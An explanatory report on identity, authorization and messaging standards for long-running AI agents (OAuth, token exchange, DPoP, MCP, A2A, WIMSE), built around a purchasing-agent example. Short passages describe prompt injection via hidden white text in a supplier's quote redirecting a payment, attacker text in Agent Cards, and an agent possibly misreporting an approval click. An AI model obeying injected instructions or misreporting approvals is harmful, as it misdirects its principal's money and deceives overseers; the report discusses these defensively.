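# Identity, communication and trust infrastructure for long-running AI agents

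## What it takes for an AI agent to act on someone's behalf for months

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and uses tools to work on a task until it finishes or someone stops it. People and firms increasingly give agents work that lasts days or months, during which the agent logs in to services, exchanges messages with other firms' agents, spends money and starts other agents to help. A better model alone does not make such work possible, because a supplier that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent also needs a way to find out whose agent it is, whether the owner allowed the order, and whom to call if the bill goes unpaid.

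The systems that supply those answers sit outside the model. Many are ordinary internet security systems, built for people using browsers and for servers inside one company. Others exist only as drafts. In February, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released a draft concept paper for comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), dated 27 October, shows that the agency was still working out principles.

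### A purchasing agent at work

A thirty-person firm that makes bicycle racks might hand its purchasing to an agent for 90 days. The agent asks suppliers' agents for quotes on steel tube and bolts, places orders, pays invoices, and starts a sub-agent to check that deliveries arrive. The purchasing manager sets the budget and the list of materials on the first day, then does other work.

The outsiders the agent deals with need to know different things about it. When a steel supplier's own agent receives the request for a trade price, the supplier wants to be sure that it comes from a real customer and not a rival collecting prices. Little is at stake, so a name the supplier can check is probably enough. When an order for four tonnes of tube arrives on day 12, the supplier must also know that the manufacturer authorized its agent to buy that much. Otherwise, the supplier may be left with cut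 steel and no buyer.

On day 40, the bank receives an instruction to pay the invoice. It needs evidence it can produce later, if the firm disputes the payment, that the firm approved this amount for this payee. The carrier is contacted by a delivery-checking program that has no account and no history. The program got its permission from the purchasing agent, which got its own from the manager. The manager may have cut the budget in week five or left the firm, so an approval given on day 1 may no longer be valid by day 60.

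### Who is asking, and for whom

The manufacturer here is the agent's principal, the person or firm on whose behalf it acts. Identifying the agent itself is harder because many firms can run copies of the same one. If a software vendor sells a purchasing agent to four hundred firms, a supplier that blocks one firm's copy for placing fake orders has no reason to block the other 399. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the agent from the agent instance, one running copy with its own user, history, tools and memory. The paper compares instances to the process numbers an operating system uses to tell running programs apart.

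Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make finer distinctions in *AI Identity*. An identity can attach to the trained model, to the agent as configured with instructions and tools, to the process running on a particular machine, or to the authority a person has lent the agent. Verifying identity at one level establishes little about the others. They point out that a certificate for the running process shows that a trusted process is at the other end of the connection but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next.

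Authentication means proving who or what is making a request, and authorization means deciding what the requester is allowed to do. The supplier authenticates the purchasing agent by establishing that the order comes from the bicycle-rack maker's agent, and authorizes it by deciding that it may order four tonnes. When an agent acts for a person, both need to be authenticated, as South explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper published in October 2025 by the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body. The service has to authenticate the software, and someone has to authenticate the human and record which permissions that person intends to give the agent. Clicking a button records that intention fairly clearly, but if the person forwards an email thread with "sort this out" at the top, the agent has to work out how much authority it has received.

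### How OAuth grants access without a password

Giving an agent the manager's password is the quickest way to put it to work, but *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several problems with sharing a password with any outside program. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form, and it gains far more access than the job needs. The user cannot revoke one program's access without revoking access for all of them, and a break-in at any one exposes all the data the password protects. OAuth, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published on its standards track in October 2012, replaces the password with an access token, a digital pass that limits what the program can access and for how long.

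OAuth has four roles. On a steel supplier's ordering site they fall out like this:

| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | Grants access | The manufacturer, through its purchasing manager |
| Client | Asks for access | The purchasing agent |
| Authorization server | Issues tokens | The supplier's login server |
| Resource server | Accepts tokens | The supplier's order system |

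A full request, in the form Hardt describes for programs that can reach the user's browser, runs as follows.

1. The agent sends the manager's browser to the login server. The link carries the agent's identifier, the scope it wants (say, `read-prices place-orders`), a `state` value by which it will recognise the reply, and a return address.
2. The login server authenticates the manager and asks whether to allow the request.
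3. If the manager agrees, the server sends the browser back with the same `state` value and an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a life of ten minutes at most.
4. The agent sends the code straight to the login server, in a request marked `grant_type=authorization_code`, and authenticates itself as it does so.
5. The server checks that it issued this code to this agent and that the return address matches the earlier one. It replies with an access token, which in Hardt's example lasts 3,600 seconds.
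6. The agent attaches the token to its order, and the order system checks the token before it accepts the order.

The agent never receives the manager's password. Because an access token lasts only an hour and the agent must work for 90 days, the login server may also issue a refresh token. The agent sends the refresh token only to that server, in exchange for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. An agent working around the clock would use 2,160 one-hour tokens in 90 days, all authorized by the manager's one click on day 1.

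Scopes can also be too broad. The supplier defines what `place-orders` allows, and it may well cover every product at any price. The manager could approve each order by hand instead, but NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

South judges that these methods work well for an agent that uses several tools inside one trust domain while its user is present. A trust domain is a set of systems, typically one firm's, that accept identities issued by the same authority. The methods do not yet work for agents that work across firms or keep running long after the user has left. The purchasing agent does both. With twenty suppliers, the manager goes through the six steps twenty times, and a supplier the agent discovers on day 50 has no arrangement with the manufacturer.

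### Delegation and impersonation

A valid token may not show who used it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, January 2020), an IETF standards-track document, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent's credentials identify only the manager, so the supplier cannot tell the two apart. If the agent orders four tonnes of tube at 3.12 in the morning, the supplier's log shows the manager placing the order. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the log shows that it ordered for the manager.

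Anyone who shares a password with an agent is letting it impersonate them, probably without thinking about it. NIST describes the practice as already common. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues repeat from another publication, 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs. These figures are second-hand and best treated as rough, but they are consistent with NIST's account.

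To obtain delegation, the agent presents the authorization server with two tokens, one for the manager and one for itself, and receives a single token that lists both. With the manager's token alone the result can only be impersonation. The field for the agent is `act`, short for actor, and it nests. When the purchasing agent starts its delivery checker, the checker's token for the carrier might contain:

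```
{
  "sub": "purchasing-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "delivery-checker",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the program now making the request, and the inner one identifies the program that started it. The standard by Jones and colleagues lets the carrier consider only the main subject and the current actor when deciding whether to release tracking data. Earlier actors are included for information only. The carrier can therefore reconstruct afterwards how the request came about, but it may not refuse the checker because something was wrong with the purchasing agent in the middle.

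### Signatures and stolen tokens

Tokens leak, and NIST notes that they are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. Most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If the purchasing agent writes its token to a log on day 30 and a contractor copies it, the contractor can order steel until the token expires. Proof of possession addresses this by using digital signatures to check that the sender of a token also holds a secret key bound to it.

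A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The agent keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It computes a signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The check fails if one character of the message changes. The signature doesn't identify the holder, so the supplier must still learn from a source it trusts that the key belongs to the manufacturer's agent.

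*HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, February 2024), an IETF standards-track document, applies the technique to web requests. The sender chooses which parts of the request to sign, such as the method, the address and the content type, adds the time and the name of the key, and attaches the signature. The receiver rebuilds the same text from the request as it arrived and checks the signature against it. Signing only selected parts keeps the signature valid when intermediaries legitimately change the others. But if the agent signs only the method, address and content type, someone in between can change an order for 200 bolts to 2,000 without invalidating the signature. To prevent this, the agent also has to sign a digest, or fingerprint, of the order.

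The corresponding method for tokens is DPoP, defined in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, September 2023), which is also on the IETF's standards track. The authorization server ties the token to the agent's public key when issuing it. With each request, the agent then sends a small proof signed with its private key, as explained in Spring's guide for Java programmers, *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens*. The contractor who copied the token from the log can't use it without that private key.

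These checks stop an outsider from passing as the agent, but they don't help when the agent itself does the wrong thing. In prompt injection, for example, text placed in material the agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. A supplier's quote might contain a line in white type telling the agent to pay a different account. An agent that obeys will send the bank a request with a genuine token and a valid signature.

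### Changing the agent or changing its surroundings

One could try to train the agent to ignore the white type. Chan and colleagues call this a system-level intervention, a change to the AI system itself, and include fine-tuning, prompting and filtering training data in the same category. They doubt that such interventions will be enough, partly because it has proved difficult to make models robust to deliberate attack. They propose also building agent infrastructure, which they define as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that mediate and influence how agents interact with and affect their environments. The definition excludes the memory and cloud computing that an agent needs to run at all.

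Chan and colleagues explain the difference by analogy with road safety. Driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras change the road and do some good even when the driver is poor. They describe the two approaches as often complementary. Speed cameras, however, deter people largely because a number plate leads to someone the police can fine, and an order from an untraceable agent provides no such link.

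Agent infrastructure has three functions in their scheme:

- **Attribution** connects actions, properties and other information to particular agents, users or other parties. It covers identity binding and certification, and it would tell the steel supplier which firm stands behind the order.
- **Interaction** shapes how agents deal with others. Communication protocols belong here, among them the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents reach tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), through which they exchange tasks. So do oversight layers, which would let the manager step in before a large payment.
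- **Response** detects and remedies harm after something has gone wrong, through incident reports and the rollback of a mistaken order.

Some of this infrastructure is useful even if nobody else adopts it. The manufacturer can add an oversight layer to its own agent right away, but an agent ID is useless until suppliers recognise it, and a communication protocol works only if both parties use it. Chan and colleagues set out such considerations but decline to say what should come first.

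### Four views of what to build

Opinion is divided on that question. NIST says agents are reviving old faults such as shared passwords and permanent keys, and it favours building the fixes on existing identity standards. Otsuka and colleagues think that designs made for humans will not work for software that anyone can copy and that may answer the same input differently twice, so they want an identity layer designed for agents from first principles. Others, with support from Chan and colleagues, care most that some person or firm is accountable for every agent. The fourth view is that the safest course is to limit what any agent can reach or spend, whoever owns it, because a credential showing what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Otsuka and colleagues also make this point about credentials. A firm could act on all four views at once, but they differ on practical questions: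 whether an agent must identify itself to the websites it uses, whether today's communication protocols withstand attack, whether permission given on day 1 can still hold on day 90, and how a seller can tell that the buyer authorised a purchase. Much also depends on how well current agents hold a role for months, and on whether agents behave any better in groups once everyone knows who owns each one.

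## How agents reach tools and one another

All four views assume that the purchasing agent can reach a steel supplier and ask for a price in a form the supplier's software can process. Agents now do this mostly through two protocols, MCP for tools and A2A for other agents. Researchers attempted something similar thirty years ago.

### The agent languages of the 1990s

In the early 1990s, a research programme backed by DARPA, the US defence research agency, produced KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. A KQML request for a steel price would have looked roughly like this:

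```
(ask-one
  :sender      purchasing-agent
  :receiver    steel-supplier
  :reply-with  q1
  :language    Prolog
  :ontology    steel-products
  :content     "price(tube_25mm, 4, P)")
```

The first word gives the message type, such as a question, a statement or a subscription to updates. The ontology is the shared vocabulary that defines terms like `tube_25mm`. From 1997 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a body of companies and universities, published a successor, FIPA-ACL, with a similar layout and stricter meanings. For example, its rules allowed an agent to send `inform` only if it believed the content. Its message types included a call for proposals, a proposal and an acceptance.

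The designers fixed meanings in advance because the programs of the time could not work them out. A program could match `price` against a stored definition, but it could not recognise "what would four tonnes cost us?" as the same question. Two firms therefore had to agree on an ontology before their agents could communicate, and nobody could write one that every steel merchant on the web would follow. Munindar Singh argued in *Agent Communication Languages* (1998) that outsiders cannot test whether an agent complies with the rule about belief, because they cannot inspect its beliefs. Companies meanwhile linked their systems through ordinary web interfaces, which human programmers studied and connected one at a time, and the agent languages stayed mostly in research.

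A language model can read the question about four tonnes as a person would, so MCP and A2A standardize the envelope of a message and leave much of the content for the model to interpret.

### Tools through MCP

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and its current revision is dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application in which the agent runs; it holds the full conversation and enforces the user's permissions. The host creates a client for each outside system, and each client communicates with exactly one server, the program that offers that system's tools. The purchasing agent's host might run one client for the manufacturer's accounts and another for the steel supplier.

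A server should receive only the context it needs, so the bolt supplier's server has no access to the steel supplier's prices. The agent can still disclose one supplier's price by including it in a request to another, which is partly why the specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call.

Each tool has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which lists the inputs it accepts. When the client sends `tools/list`, the steel supplier's server might return `check_stock`, `request_quote` and `place_order`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) permits the list to vary with the caller's permissions, so an agent that may only ask for prices might never see `place_order`. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, and the client sends the call in JSON, a text format made of labelled fields:

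```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "request_quote",
    "arguments": {
      "item": "steel tube, 25 mm",
      "tonnes": 4,
      "deliver_by": "2026-12-18"
    }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries a block with the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The server might reply:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
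    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Quote q_81f3: 4 t at $1,450 per tonne, valid 14 days"
    }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

If the supplier needs the steel grade before it can give a price, the server returns `input_required` with its question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. If the delivery date has already passed, the server returns a text error message that the model can read and act on.

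The server connects one call to the next only through a handle it issues, here `q_81f3`, which the model must supply again when it places the order. An agent that gets a quote on day 3 and orders on day 12 must store the handle for nine days. The specification advises servers to check the caller's permission on every call, so that knowing the handle is not enough to use it. It also advises them to state the handle's lifetime in the tool's description, where the model will see it.

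The specification also recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It uses the word "should", which in such documents means strong advice that implementers may depart from for good reason. A manager who set the budget on day 1 and went back to other work is not available to deny a call, and the protocol cannot detect the manager's absence.

### How an MCP server asks for authorization

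Authorization is optional in MCP, and a supplier could leave its public price list open to anyone. For a server on the web that does restrict access, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lays down this sequence:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the standard web code 401 and points to a metadata file, preferably adding the scope the client will need.
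2. The client reads the file and finds the supplier's authorization server.
3. The client identifies itself. The recommended way is to use a web address as its identifier, from which the authorization server fetches a description of the client.
4. The manager approves the request in a browser, through OAuth, and the client receives an access token. The client must state which MCP server the token is for.
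5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the server must refuse any token issued for a different server.

Because of the third step, a supplier that the agent discovers on day 50 need not have registered the agent beforehand, but the manager still has to be present for the fourth step. The manager is also needed if the agent has permission only to read prices and then tries to order. The server returns code 403 with the missing scope, and the client should request a broader token. The authorization server may issue a refresh token so that the manager doesn't have to approve access every hour, but the client must not rely on getting one.

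### What the July revision changed

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major changes since the November 2025 revision. The largest is the removal of sessions. Previously, the client and server began with a handshake, and the server could keep track of the connection. Each request is now self-contained, so any of the supplier's machines can answer it. In the release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that developers had asked for this change because they wanted more reliable servers that were easier to scale. Requests now also carry the tool's name in a header outside the message body. A firm's network gateway could use that header to allow `request_quote` and block `place_order` without reading the body.

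The simpler design leaves more work to server developers. If a connection breaks while the client is waiting for a response, the client loses it and must send the request again under a new number. The supplier may already have booked the order, so a server that takes orders needs its own way to recognise a repeat, such as a purchase-order number. Otherwise, the manufacturer may receive the same order of tube twice.

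The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, presents an optional extension called Tasks as the standard way to handle long-running jobs. The server replies with a task handle, and the client checks progress with `tasks/get` and supplies any further input with `tasks/update`. Tasks had been an experimental part of the core protocol before the July revision redesigned it. The maintainers have also promised to keep features working for at least twelve months after marking them for removal, so a 90-day agent should be able to finish with the features it started with.

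### Other agents through A2A

With an MCP tool, the supplier decides in advance what a caller can ask. It might prefer to offer its own agent, which can discuss the order, check with the mill and reply on Thursday. A2A is designed for this case. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The supplier's agent may call MCP tools to look up its stock, but the purchasing agent never sees them.

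The developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card describes an agent and how to reach it. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is a unit of work with its own ID, and an artifact is the task's output, which here would be the quote.

The card is a JSON file. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, it must give the agent's name, description, version, capabilities, skills, accepted formats and the addresses where it takes requests. The manufacturer would first want to know whose agent it is, but the field for the organization that provides the agent is optional, so a valid card can omit it.

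The purchasing agent fetches the card, takes the first listed address whose message format it can use, and sends its request. Shortened, it might read:

```
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-91",
    "parts": [{
      "text": "Please quote for 4 tonnes of 25 mm steel tube, delivered by 18 December."
    }]
  },
  "configuration": {
    "returnImmediately": true,
    "taskPushNotificationConfig": {
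      "url": "<manufacturer's callback address>",
      "authentication": {
        "scheme": "Bearer",
        "credentials": "<secret for this task>"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

In the MCP version, the supplier's schema had a separate field for the quantity. Here the quantity is part of an English sentence, and the supplier's model has to extract it. A message can also carry structured data, but the two firms would have to agree between themselves on the fields, which is a small version of the old ontology problem.

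The supplier's agent can answer a simple question on the spot. For anything longer it opens a task, which moves through these states:

| State | What it could mean for the quote |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The supplier's agent has received the request |
| Working | It is checking stock |
| Input required | It needs the steel grade |
| Authorization required | It needs permission to see the trade account |
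| Completed | The quote is ready |
| Failed | The stock system broke down |
| Canceled | The purchasing agent withdrew the request |
| Rejected | The supplier turned the request down |

A ninth state is only a placeholder for a missing value. Completed, failed, canceled and rejected are final states, and sending another message to a task in any of them produces an error.

By default, the call does not return until the task finishes or needs something, which would leave the purchasing agent waiting on an open connection for three days. If the agent sets `returnImmediately`, it can instead ask for the task's status at intervals, keep a stream open for updates, or register a callback address, known as a webhook. A2A Project's *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A* recommends webhooks for tasks lasting hours or days. When the quote is ready, the supplier's agent sends it to the address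 in the example, along with the secret. The same notice may arrive twice, so the manufacturer's receiver must handle duplicates. It must also check that the manufacturer started the task.

Work of this length also has to survive restarts. Ghumare points out that the default store in the project's software keeps tasks in memory, so a supplier that updates its system on Wednesday would lose Thursday's quote unless it had switched to a database. If the purchasing agent loses its task IDs, it can use a request added in version 1.0 to list its tasks.

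An agent whose task needs authorization can pass the request up a chain. If the carrier's agent asks the delivery checker for an approval, the checker can mark its own task as needing authorization and refer the question to the purchasing agent, which can refer it to the manager. Credentials should be sent outside that chain, since every agent along it could otherwise read them. Marking a task as needing authorization does not grant it, and an approval given for one interruption does not automatically cover later messages.

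### What a signature on an Agent Card proves

Version 0.3 of A2A, from July 2025, introduced signatures on cards, and version 1.0 specified how to sign them. The supplier puts the card's fields in a standard order, signs them, and attaches a reference to its public key. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, cards may carry signatures and clients should verify them, but neither is required.

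Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes signed cards as a feature for "cryptographic identity verification". That is generous. Ghumare, writing for the foundation that hosts the protocol, is more careful: a signature shows that nobody has altered the card, and the client must decide separately whether to trust the organization behind the key. A fraudster could register a domain one letter away from the steel supplier's, publish a card there and sign it with a key of its own. The signature would check out. (The card's text also ends up in the client model's prompt, which gives attackers another opening.)

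### How agents find one another

A supplier usually publishes its agent's card at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the agent's own domain. Because this path is standard, another agent that knows the domain can find the card without a search. Suppliers that don't want to publish everything there can keep a fuller card for callers who authenticate.

The domain-name system, which turns internet names into server addresses, offers a similar route. A supplier could put a record for its agent under an agreed name in its own domain, and the purchasing agent would look up that record first. Whoever controls the domain controls the record, so the purchasing agent would also need to start with the right domain.

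An agent that doesn't know of any suppliers needs a registry, a searchable list of agents. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* allows for company catalogues and public marketplaces, and for writing a known agent's address into the client's settings. But the project has not defined a common interface for searching a registry, and Ghumare notes that version 1.0 did not include one. FIPA specified a yellow-pages service for agents in the 1990s. A2A also has no shared vocabulary of skills. Cards describe skills with names, tags and examples, so determining whether "metal sections" includes steel tube requires a model or a hand-written table.

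The internet draft *AI Agent Discovery* (July 2026) covers more discovery methods than A2A's own approach. Before work starts, an agent can read a local file, resolve a fixed domain name or fetch a well-known address. The draft also lets the agent query a discovery source during a task, alongside reasoning and acting. A2A's fixed path is enough for the steel supplier the manufacturer has used for years, and it involves no third party. On day 50, when the usual bolt supplier has run out and the agent knows of no other, only the query helps. Whoever answers it can influence which suppliers get the business, and could charge them for it. A2A's path is part of a released specification, whereas an internet draft has no formal standing.

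### Who governs the protocols and who uses them

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which launched in December 2025 as part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and a competing protocol from IBM merged into A2A that August. A2A 1.0, the first stable version, was released on 12 March 2026. A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August, which could make it easier for businesses to switch AI providers, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reported 247 member organizations that month. The foundation is an industry consortium, and neither protocol is an IETF standard.

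New versions take time to spread. The project's JavaScript software reached 1.0 in July, four months after the specification. An A2A request without a version number is still treated as version 0.3. The manufacturer should expect its twenty suppliers to use different versions.

In July, the maintainers of MCP reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. These counts are a poor measure of how many agents are in use, because automated builds download the same package repeatedly. Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company, gave a more concrete figure in the maintainers' announcement, saying that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries its customers run each month.

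The evidence for A2A is weaker. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organizations, and the large cloud providers can all host A2A agents. Its most specific example is Huawei, which uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat so that Huawei's assistant can start messages and calls. These companies arranged the link beforehand. The foundation does not say how many tasks pass between firms with no prior arrangement, the kind of exchange the purchasing agent would need on day 50. In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, Edwards (2026) judges that communication and tool access have largely converged on A2A and MCP, but warns that announcements do not reliably indicate use. Edwards runs two companies in digital identity, the layer he considers least settled.

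### Honesty, bargaining and remedies

MCP and A2A do not check whether a message is sincere, so both would correctly deliver a price that a steel supplier's agent does not intend to honour. MCP instructs clients to treat a server's descriptions of how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server. An A2A card is an agent's description of itself. FIPA had a rule against insincere statements, which MCP and A2A lack, but nobody could enforce it.

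A2A has no rules for bargaining either, whereas FIPA-ACL gave proposals and acceptances their own message types. If the purchasing agent replies "that price works for us, can you do Friday?" in A2A, the two firms may disagree about whether it has bought four tonnes of tube. They have to settle this themselves, for example by contract or by agreeing that only a call to `place_order` counts as an order. Payment uses separate protocols alongside A2A.

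Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They have reason to stress this gap because they are proposing a legal registry to fill it, but their description fits both specifications. A2A lets a client cancel a task only while it is unfinished, and it has no message for a complaint, refund or dispute. If the supplier's agent took the order as a task and the tube arrives in the wrong diameter, the task stays completed and the purchasing manager will have to phone the supplier.

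## The case for reusing existing identity standards

Many identity engineers think that the purchasing agent needs no new kind of identity. They see an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that has to identify itself to other software. Companies have spent years giving workloads names, credentials and limited permissions. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo, who works for Amazon's cloud business AWS, recalls an IETF meeting in Montreal where several working groups approached agents separately and people kept proposing token formats that duplicated existing ones. Lombardo concluded that the problem was an "assembly gap" in putting existing standards together, not a "standards gap".

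In the internet draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (6 July 2026), Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues try to combine existing identity standards without defining a new protocol. They describe an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a set of functions that a firm can spread over several products. The six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Okta, Ping Identity and Defakto sell identity systems built on such standards, so they stand to gain from the case for reusing them.

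Lombardo accepts that agents are riskier than ordinary services because they choose their tools as they go and often cross from one firm's systems to another's within a single task. Someone who stole an agent's credentials could have the access of a trusted employee. Lombardo argues that these risks call for shorter-lived credentials and narrower permissions, but that the supplier needs to know the same things about an agent as about any other program. Kalyanasundaram, of the software company WSO2, takes a similar position in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*. He would extend OAuth, OpenID Connect (which adds login information to OAuth) and SCIM (a standard for creating and closing accounts), and would invent a new mechanism only as a last resort.

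### A name and a credential

AIMS is a stack in which each layer relies on the ones below it. At the bottom is an identifier, in a format from Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), an IETF working group. The most established version of that format comes from SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. The purchasing agent's SPIFFE identifier might be:

```
spiffe://rack-maker.example/purchasing/agent-7
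```

The first part, `rack-maker.example`, is the trust domain, here the manufacturer. The rest identifies one workload inside it. Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which must stay the same for as long as the identity exists because permissions and logs refer to it. The delivery checker is a separate workload, so it would have its own identifier.

The rule doesn't specify when one agent becomes another. If the vendor replaces the underlying model on day 40, `agent-7` can keep its name but behave quite differently. Otsuka and colleagues describe this gap between levels of identity.

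Anyone can type a name into a message, so the next layer is a credential that ties the name to a cryptographic key. In WIMSE, this credential can be either the type of certificate websites use or a Workload Identity Token, a signed piece of text that links the agent's name to its public key. Both must have an expiry time, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend making them short-lived.

AIMS calls static API keys an antipattern for agent identity because they work for whoever holds them, do not identify the caller, typically stay valid for a long time and are hard to replace. It is a little inconsistent on the first point, since one of the SPIFFE formats it accepts is also a bearer credential, which a thief could use, though only until it expires.

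### The checks before a credential is issued

A program that has just started has no credential to prove who it is. Someone could give it a secret, but then someone has to store and replace that secret. IETF's *Workload Identity* (2025), a draft from the WIMSE group, describes the usual alternative, in which the platform that runs the program signs a statement about it.

AIMS adds a step called posture assessment. When the manufacturer's cloud platform starts the purchasing agent, the issuing service gathers facts about it, such as which machine it runs on, how it is configured and whether its software matches the approved version. If these facts satisfy the manufacturer's policy, the service issues a credential that lasts perhaps an hour. The agent has to renew the credential before it expires, and renewal can fail if somebody has replaced the software in the meantime.

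One fact may be enough for a program that only looks up prices, while a program that pays invoices might need several, including evidence from secure hardware. Kasselman and colleagues prescribe no particular check, so two firms can issue credentials in the same format based on very different evidence, and a supplier may not be able to tell the credentials apart. The checks they list concern the software and its surroundings, so an agent that has just read a malicious instruction in a supplier's quote would probably pass them.

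Another rule, that the language model must never have access to credentials, does address that attack. The model only produces a request to call `place_order`, and the ordinary program around it attaches the token and sends the order. An instruction in white type can't make the model email the token to an attacker, because the model never receives the token. But the instruction can still make the model request a payment, and the program will attach a valid token to that request. If the agent can run commands on its own machine, the firm also has to keep the credentials somewhere those commands can't reach.

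### Proof with each request

With mutual TLS, an agent can authenticate itself while opening an encrypted connection. The agent checks the certificate of the supplier's order system, as a browser checks a website's, and the order system also checks the agent's. This works well when the two connect directly, but many firms put a gateway between them. The gateway ends the agent's connection and opens another, so the order system receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

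For such cases WIMSE has a proof token, which the agent signs with its private key and sends along with its identity token. Its contents might be:

```
{
  "aud": "steel-supplier-orders",
  "exp": 1796119260,
  "jti": "c41f-0092",
  "wth": "<hash of the agent's identity token>"
}
```

- `aud`, the audience, states who should receive the proof. If the agent sends one to the bolt supplier, the bolt supplier can't use it to pose as the agent at the steel supplier.
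- `exp` is the expiry time, in seconds since 1970.
- `jti` is a unique number, by which the supplier can recognise and refuse a second copy.
- `wth` is a fingerprint of the identity token, so nobody can pair the proof with another agent's name.

Agents may instead use the HTTP Message Signatures described earlier. The WIMSE version requires the agent to sign a digest of the content, so the supplier would notice if someone changed the order.

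### A token exchange for the steel order

Once the supplier knows which program is calling, it has to decide what that program may do. AIMS uses OAuth here. The agent can obtain a token for itself or for the person or firm it serves. For the steel order it needs delegation, which it can get through token exchange by sending its authorization server this request:

```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
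subject_token=<token for the manufacturer>
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token=<the agent's own identity token>
actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience=steel-supplier-orders
scope=place-orders
```

The server checks both tokens and its own policy, then returns a new token. Decoded, it could contain:

```
{
  "iss": "login.rack-maker.example",
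  "aud": "steel-supplier-orders",
  "exp": 1796122800,
  "scope": "place-orders",
  "sub": "rack-maker",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://rack-maker.example/purchasing/agent-7"
  }
}
```

The outer `sub` identifies the firm, and `act` identifies the agent placing the order on its behalf. The token does not include the budget, so the two firms would have to agree on a field for it, or the manufacturer would have to enforce the limit before the order is sent.

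Even the agent's name can appear in different fields. Kasselman and colleagues put it in `client_id` and reserve `sub` for the user. A supplier whose software checks only `act` would miss it, so anyone combining existing standards has to resolve such mismatches.

Inside the supplier, the order may pass from the order system to stock control and billing. If each system passes the agent's access token to the next, a thief could steal it from any of them. AIMS recommends exchanging the access token, when the order arrives, for a transaction token that works only for that order. Someone who finds the transaction token in a log can't use it to place a different order.

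For an unusually large order, the authorization server can send the manager a notification and wait for approval. A click in the agent's own window isn't enough, because the agent could misreport it. The authors admit that the existing protocol for such notifications works poorly for an agent when the need for approval arises halfway through a job. Lombardo points to a newer draft, *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, in which the supplier's system would start the approval process.

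### Records and policy

Monitoring sits above authorization. Each access decision must leave a tamper-evident record of the agent's identifier, the person or firm it acted for, the resource, the action, the decision and the time. The record must also include the posture assessment that influenced the decision and any later withdrawal of access. If the manufacturer disputed the day-40 payment, the bank could show that `agent-7` instructed it to pay the steel supplier $5,800 on the manufacturer's behalf. That would be much better evidence than a log entry for a shared key, although it wouldn't prove that the manager wanted the steel.

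AIMS specifies almost nothing in its top layers, policy and compliance. Kasselman and colleagues ask each firm to write its own rules and compare its logs against them, since the right rules depend on the business and the jurisdiction. They also don't specify how to turn a mission such as "keep us in steel for 90 days" into a list of permissions. It is reasonable for a standard to stop there, but a firm that implemented all of AIMS would still have to work out for itself whether four tonnes of steel is too much.

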